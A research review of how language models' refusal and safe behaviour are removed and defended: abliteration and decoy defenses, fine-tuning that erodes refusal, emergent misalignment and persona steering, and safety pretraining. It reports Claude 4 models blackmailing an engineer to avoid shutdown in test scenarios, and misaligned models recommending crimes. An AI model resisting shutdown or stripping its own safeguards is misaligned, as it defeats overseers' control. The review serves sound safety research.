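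If the refusal part of the difference has length 3 and the decoy part has length 30, the attacker's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the real one. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on this overlap that falls as the decoy grows. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, because removing 30 units along a slightly tilted direction can also remove 3 units of refusal, which is all of it in this example. Their experiments suggest that the choice of decoy matters. Random decoys at right angles to refusal lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%, but decoys optimized against a simulated attack lowered it to 1.8%.

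Muhamed and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of defenses, using attackers who adapt. One kind of attacker recomputes the direction after each removal and removes the new one, for up to eight rounds. Another searches automatically for damaging changes to the weights. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered under attack and the share of harmless XSTest requests that it answered without an attack. RepBend and Circuit Breakers are two other defenses that retrain the model's internal representations.

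| Defense | One removal | Worst result over eight rounds | Automated weight changes | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

All four defenses look excellent against a single removal, but at its worst each fails on more than half of the requests under repeated removal. This happened even though the repeated-removal test used a stronger version of the decoy defense, with eight groups of decoys. A defense tested only against a single removal, such as the long refusals, may therefore be much weaker than it appears.

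ReFAT's low compliance with harmless requests conflicts with the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues reported. The test sets and judges differed, and the two groups may not have tested equivalent models. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

RepBend's resistance to weight changes is the best sign in this comparison that spreading refusal works better than hiding it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training entangles refusal with many parameters, while a search can more easily target a few edited neurons. They didn't test that explanation, and ReFAT, which also retrains the model, did almost as badly as no defense. They also tried to spread refusal across eight random directions by editing weights but abandoned the idea after poor early results, so dispersing an existing mechanism seems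 harder than training a new one.

One run of the decoy method takes about two minutes on a single processor, and an extra correction raised compliance with harmless requests to 99.2%. Attackers who knew about the decoys and looked for the edited neurons regained only part of their attack's effectiveness. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tested another way of hiding the refusal signal, with more modest results. It replaced refusal activations with random substitutes and adjusted later weights to decode them. After an attack on the refusal direction, this raised the refusal score by 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B and 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B, with a greater loss of ability in Gemma.

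Decoys protect a model only if attackers can't get its original weights, since anyone who has them can ignore the edited copy. Muhamed and colleagues assume the original weights are unavailable. They also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning could change the refusal mechanism without the attacker finding its direction.

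## What further fine-tuning does to safe behavior

When companies fine-tune a model for their own work, they can make it less cautious without meaning to. If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could try to find those weights and keep them fixed during further training. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found such a set in two Llama 2 chat models and tried to protect it, but ordinary training still removed most refusals.

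### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

Wei and colleagues scored each weight by

I = average of |W × g|

where W is the weight's value and g is the slope of the loss with respect to it. Apart from ignoring the sign, this is the estimate that Xie and colleagues used for neurons. Wei and colleagues calculated it separately for refusals of harmful requests and for answers to ordinary ones, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

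Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score a little under 40% on those tests, so the loss of ability may be larger than it looks. A related method, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix, did less damage to general ability. In one case it raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

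Many of the weights that matter most for refusal also matter for ordinary answers. When Wei and colleagues removed the top refusal weights without first excluding those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safe behavior can't be cleanly separated from a model's other behavior.

In the freezing test, the researchers held the highest-ranked safety weights fixed while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on a few ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

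| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights, more than three times the critical 3%, made almost no difference. Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to remove most refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but they didn't look for any.

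Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing even if the weight that produces its refusal signal is frozen, because other weights can still change that weight's input or the signals that compete with its output. Suppose a frozen weight of one half multiplies an input of 6, giving a refusal signal of 3, and the model refuses because its compliance signal is only 2. Fine-tuning could change earlier layers so that the input drops to 2 and the refusal signal to 1, or change later layers so that the compliance signal rises to 4. The model would stop refusing in either case.

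### How training gets around a frozen mechanism

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that compliance outweighs refusal. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 ordinary examples and measured the attack success rate before and after. They also tested versions that had first received extra refusal training.

| Model | Before | After |
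|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard chat version | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, standard chat version | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% |

Extra refusal training made the models look perfectly safe before further fine-tuning but gave them little or no protection after it. The further fine-tuning also hurt Llama's general ability, with the standard version's MMLU score falling from 68.6 to 55.0. Qwen's fell only from 74.3 to 69.7, so its loss of refusal is harder to attribute to general damage.

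Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples that conflicted least with safety still caused the collapse. In Llama, attack success exceeded 50% in every such test. An unlucky choice of data can make the collapse worse, but safety can collapse without one.

To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues converted the model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the damaged Llama, the preference for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the preference for compliance words grew earlier and ended up higher. Copying the undamaged model's last-layer state into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal.

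They conclude from this that refusal fails in the final layer, but the copying test is weak evidence for that. The state after the last layer almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore refusal no matter where the damage had started. The layer-by-layer readings are more informative, although they show only what the model favors, not which change caused it.

After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples weakened refusal, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any further training, starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the internal representations behind safety survived. But Qi and colleagues saw a similar effect in base models with no safety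 training, so the phrase may just reactivate something the model learned in pretraining.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing as a defense against harmful training data in six models from four families. They first fine-tuned the models without freezing anything, then copied each original model's complete internal state into its damaged version, one layer at a time. Copying at a shallow layer didn't help, but past a certain depth the model refused again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the change came at layer 15 of 32.

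They then froze every layer up to and including the critical one, plus a small margin in Llama, and repeated the training. After training on a hundred harmful examples, Llama's refusal rate still fell from over 90% to at most 1%, and the other five models did about as badly. The depth at which copying restored refusal had moved to layers 27 and 28, well above the frozen layers. This is the clearest evidence that training can bypass a mechanism it can't change. The frozen layers computed exactly what they had before, but training changed how the layers above them used the result.

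The damaged models also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier trained on the original models' activations usually scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones when applied to the damaged models. Lee and colleagues point out that base models can make this distinction almost as well, which fits what Arditi and colleagues found. The harmful training had removed the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

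Freezing the lower layers preserved some safe behavior that the refusal rate does not capture. In OLMo 2 13B, a safety classifier rated 89% to 95% of responses unsafe after unrestricted training, but only 23% to 63% when the lower layers were frozen. Across the six models, freezing raised the share of responses that were rated safe despite containing no standard refusal from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that removing 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B eliminated the refusal phrases but left the warnings.

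Freezing also worked when only a few percent of the training examples were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. With a somewhat larger share of harmful examples, refusal dropped to around 10%. A company that offers fine-tuning could use freezing to protect customers whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but an attacker would use more harmful data.

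After fine-tuning, a model's original refusal direction can still be useful, but at a different layer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the layer with the best refusal direction can shift. In a Llama 2 7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data, building the original model's direction into the weights of the new layer cut the success rate of one optimized attack from 31% to 4%.

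### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also change safe behaviors other than refusal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it didn't appear with two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational. The second control shows that exposure to insecure code can't be the whole cause, and what the code implied about its writer seems to have mattered more.

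Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on one type of answer in one area, they asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

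Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and fine-tuning on the sets of correct answers never did. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but not until 75% of the code answers were wrong.

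Rates of misalignment after fine-tuning vary a great deal between models and datasets. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models of only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out far more of it than others.

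Emergent misalignment is different from losing refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that misaligned models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. A refusal mechanism, whether localized or diffuse, seems to offer little protection against emergent misalignment. With reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini, however, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the one with it.

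### Many behaviors and a few controls

Wang and colleagues found that a few directions control a change that seems diffuse because it affects answers about money, politics and medicine at once. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then kept the ten that most strongly changed the model's behavior when used for steering.

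The strongest feature was named "toxic persona" because it is usually active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set. It rose even when only 5% of the training answers were wrong and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

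According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result without an autoencoder. They computed a difference-in-means direction from a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

Steering also works in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models and produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. Steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models nearly to normal. They traced the features to web pages in a pretraining dataset and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the material for misaligned behavior was present before fine-tuning.

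The unsafe behavior involves a few directions rather than a single one. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training sets activated different combinations of the ten features.

Why would training on code change a shared direction, when it could just teach the model to write bad code? Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, so strengthening it lowers the training loss, and everything else the persona does comes along with it. A small model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let the tendency to misbehave on topic k be

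s_k = z + t_k

where z is a shared persona and t_k is specific to the topic. The model misbehaves when s_k exceeds 0.75. Since z and t_k contribute equally to the sum, each training step on a topic moves both by the same amount.

| Training so far | Shared z | Code | Health | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure code | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure code, then good health advice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
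| Insecure code, then secure code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on insecure code makes the model misbehave everywhere. Good health advice then fixes every topic except code.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice, for 35 steps of four examples each. Retraining on secure code left only one ambiguous answer on the misalignment test. Retraining on health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned, and that model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

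Safe behavior can therefore be very broad and still be easy to overturn, because one small change to a shared control moves all of it. Its dependence on that control also makes it easy to restore. The number of topics a model behaves well on is almost no guide to how much training it would take to change that behavior. Since a persona is a sort of default, this is also a reason to doubt that default caution would necessarily resist fine-tuning better than a gated exception. Whether better pretraining data would make the default harder to move is a separate question.

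### The Assistant as a default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) located the default persona. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in normal operation minus the average over all the characters.

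Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it said it came from São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a malicious character. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Caution is a default here in a fairly literal sense, because harmless behavior is part of the character the model normally plays.

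Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional, therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

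Distance from the assistant end was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Distance can't be the whole explanation, because "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from that end and the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default makes harmful answers possible, but how harmful they are depends on the character that replaces it.

To keep the models from drifting, the researchers set a minimum value for their position on the axis:

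h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position allowed along v. With τ = 4, an activation at position 1 moves to 4 and one at 6 stays where it is, whereas ordinary steering would shift both. Lu and colleagues applied this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at about the assistant's typical position. Harmful answers to the malicious-character prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

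The models also answered better in the conversations that had gone wrong. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the suicidal user, Llama recognized signs of serious distress.

All of this drift happened during conversations, with the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning may push models the same way, since Vetter and colleagues found that training on misaligned data suppressed features related to the assistant's identity. But nobody has shown that a limit calibrated on the original model would still work after fine-tuning, which could move both the axis and the model's position on it. Lu and colleagues say post-training only loosely tethers models to the assistant persona, and propose strengthening the persona during training and stabilizing it afterwards.

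### Six objectives for the same task

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can also change its objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six objectives on four kinds of ordinary material: school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

Two of them were supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on pairs of better and worse answers but leaves out ORPO's imitation term. Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model links the behavior to being asked for it. The last objective adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

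L = L_task + λD

where D is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It resembles the constrained objective of Qi and colleagues, except that theirs concentrates on the opening of the reply.

The choice of training objective made little difference to safety with up to about 50,000 tokens of training. With 200,000 tokens or more, attack success on the mathematics task rose most under supervised fine-tuning and DPO and ended up lowest under ORPO. But the differences were small when averaged over all amounts of training and five attacks.

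| Objective | Attack success, mathematics | Attack success, other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% | 11.9–12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9–12.3% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8–12.3% |
| Inoculation | 10.1% | 11.2–12.4% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5–11.9% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0–12.0% |

The margin of error is between 1 and 2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the objectives on the other three tasks. The KL penalty has the highest attack success rate in mathematics, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that it limits vulnerability. ORPO's advantage in mathematics came with lower accuracy. After 800,000 tokens, it had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

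These rates are also far below the ones Guo and colleagues measured after 100 examples. A likely reason is that Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the standard Llama, attack success after 100 examples was 2.4%, compared with 75.4% without it, but it rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Limiting how the weights can change may matter more than the objective at first, but the protection weakens as the number of examples grows.

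The objectives differed more clearly in their effect on the model's persona. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed these traits more often. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. Scores for bias, toxicity and truthfulness mostly stayed stable under all the objectives, so the drift was narrower than emergent misalignment.

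The data differed somewhat between methods, because DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe answers marked as worse. Those answers may have contributed to ORPO's results, although the model trained with DPO saw them too and still drifted. The KL penalty is better evidence that the objective matters, since it kept the persona stable without using unsafe answers. However, it didn't reduce attack success. Inoculation prompting looked better against attacks at large budgets, but the persona drifted. A developer who wants to preserve both kinds of safe behavior would have to test for each after fine-tuning.

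## Building caution in during pretraining and character training

Safety training usually comes last, after a model has learned to continue almost any text, and a hundred ordinary fine-tuning examples can undo much of it. Several groups have therefore tried to instill caution earlier or more deeply. Some remove dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data so the model never learns it. Others add text in which people and AI systems behave cautiously. Anthropic has also trained models on the reasons for good behavior and on descriptions of the character it wants them to have. Removing knowledge can make a model safer, but it can't make caution the default, because it doesn't change how the model tends to behave.

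### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of removal in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about the biology most relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then removes only the flagged documents it rates as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document.

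The standard test uses public multiple-choice questions as a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering didn't harm their general abilities.

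The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all, though it quickly defeated Circuit Breakers, the defense that retrains a model's internal representations. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to restore access to it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

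O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The benchmark and its datasets, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

### Why missing knowledge isn't caution

In a different test, filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, and a filtered model connected to a search engine could get the missing information in the same way. Models trained with Circuit Breakers resisted answering even with the abstract, so the two defenses complement each other. But no defense or combination of defenses worked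 when the models were first fine-tuned on the subject and then given the abstract with each question.

A model that lacks knowledge and a model that refuses may both look safe when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but they behave differently in other situations.

| Situation | Model that lacks the knowledge | Model that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Guesses, usually wrongly | Declines |
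| Question with the missing facts supplied | Answers | Declines |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | Still doesn't know | May answer |
| After its refusal direction is gone | Still doesn't know | Usually answers |

Ignorance fits neither toy design A nor toy design B. It holds up so well because there is no danger signal to delete, no permission signal to force up and no threshold to move. A chat model that lacked the knowledge might still decline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it doesn't recognize a name. But that would be caution about being wrong, and it could disappear once the prompt supplied the facts.

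One result seems to contradict the last row of the table. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the models' activations with optimized vectors, scores on the multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far. Scores on the version without visible answer choices didn't, so the researchers suspect the vectors brought out test-taking shortcuts rather than hidden knowledge of biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

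Removal works less well for a skill that a model can put together from harmless parts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

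| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. By contrast, a model can't easily work out facts about a particular virus from the rest of biology. As with the filtered biology models, the scores measure what Kimi can do, not how often it would decline to do it.

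Developers could also keep the knowledge but deliberately localize it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes a way to put knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses into separate modules that can be switched on or off. This would suit a company that serves a model to customers it has checked. It would be less useful to a company that publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads the modules could presumably switch them on.

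### Rewriting the web for a small model

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere in its training data, so developers would have to add data as well as remove it to change that tendency.

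Korbak and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 by attaching human preference scores to pretraining text, so that the model learned which text people preferred while it learned to predict text. Their models had only around 100 million parameters. Maini, Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote those in the middle of the scale as educational versions that explain the dangers. They turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses and says why, and then into short moral lessons in the style of ordinary web pages. They also scattered a special warning tag through unsafe text.

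Before any safety training, the resulting base model completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text. After the same kind of safety training, all the versions looked about equally safe. The difference came back when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows attack success after that fine-tuning. Each row from the third onward adds to the one above.

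| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of unsafe documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe than ordinary web text did. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The moral lessons lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, the refusals by 8.5 and the warning tags by about 12. These figures don't support Maini and colleagues' description of the moral lessons as the step that helped most.

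The warning tags were the most effective ingredient, and they look more like a gated exception that the model learned early than a general reluctance. A tag that appears only in unsafe text teaches the model to represent danger as something separate, which is how a danger detector works. The researchers also built a text-generation program that uses the tag. At each step, the program checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next and discards the half of the candidate continuations where it is most likely. Any safety that comes from this program depends on that one signal and on somebody running the program.

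Learning it early did help. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during later fine-tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%. But mathematics is a mild test, and when O'Brien and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning attacks on models from this project, the versions trained on filtered data weren't consistently more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also vulnerable to attacks that put a few example answers in the prompt.

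On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, safety pretraining didn't increase over-refusal, although the paper's introduction does mention a modest cost of this kind.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AI described in their training data. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary data and another on data with almost no text about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

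The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting action, such as avoiding a shutdown. Of these, 2,671 came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered situations like them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the base models, told that they were AI assistants, chose the harmful action.

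| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Almost no text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The 6% is the most impressive figure, because the model was trained on no documents written for those scenarios. The 45% needs more caution, because it is close to the 50% that random choice between two options would produce. The ordinary model may have had hardly any preference. If so, the documents about good behavior did more to give the model a disposition it lacked than to correct a bad one. The 31% for the model trained on little text about AI is some evidence against this, since removing that text lowered the rate without teaching good behavior.

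Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: about 2 million example conversations, then preference training. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Perhaps bad behavior is easier to train away when the model's earlier training data described it, which would fit Maini and colleagues' result with the safest documents.

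Developers may not have to add the good documents from the start of training to get this effect. Adding them only during the last 1% gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but in the model that had the documents throughout, scores on two of the tests, one on school science and one on physical common sense, fell by 11 points. Each model was trained once, so some of that drop could be chance.

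Training on documents about well-behaved AI didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment. If a shared persona controls that effect, the documents either didn't change the persona or didn't change it enough.

A more serious doubt is whether the benefit lasts. Tice and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning that the leading companies now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments that include it, using the same synthetic documents. The bad documents made a model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. One percent of the pretraining data can evidently change how a small model answers short questions about AI behavior, but nobody has shown that it makes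 a modern reasoning model cautious when doing real work.

### Advice about dilemmas

Anthropic has tried teaching reasons and character to larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had not covered such situations, rather than because training had accidentally rewarded the behavior. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had it acting by itself with tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

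A small, related experiment supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its caution was tied to the Claude character, which depended on context, much as in the work on the Assistant Axis.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios that offered an unethical shortcut and kept only the responses in which the model didn't take it. They compared training on these responses with training on ones that also discussed the ethics of the choice. They also tried a different set of conversations, in which the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions across three kinds of test (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime).

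| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much of the best test-like data. The effect also generalized further, as the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test suppressed the tested behavior without improving the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate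 near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training of this kind therefore has a hidden drawback, because the test no longer gives reliable warning of other misbehavior.

The last step in producing the advice about dilemmas was to have Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left that step out, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the answers, rather than their being about dilemmas, must therefore account for most of the effect. It is harder to tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from the reasons in the answers or simply from better judgments about what to do.

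### Constitutional documents and what lasts

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The method resembles that of Tice and colleagues, but the documents describe a specific character in much more detail, and the stories narrate the character's thoughts. Although few of the documents and stories involved blackmail, training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's contents less well from question-and-answer versions of the documents than from the documents themselves, perhaps because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and learn from chat mainly how to use it.

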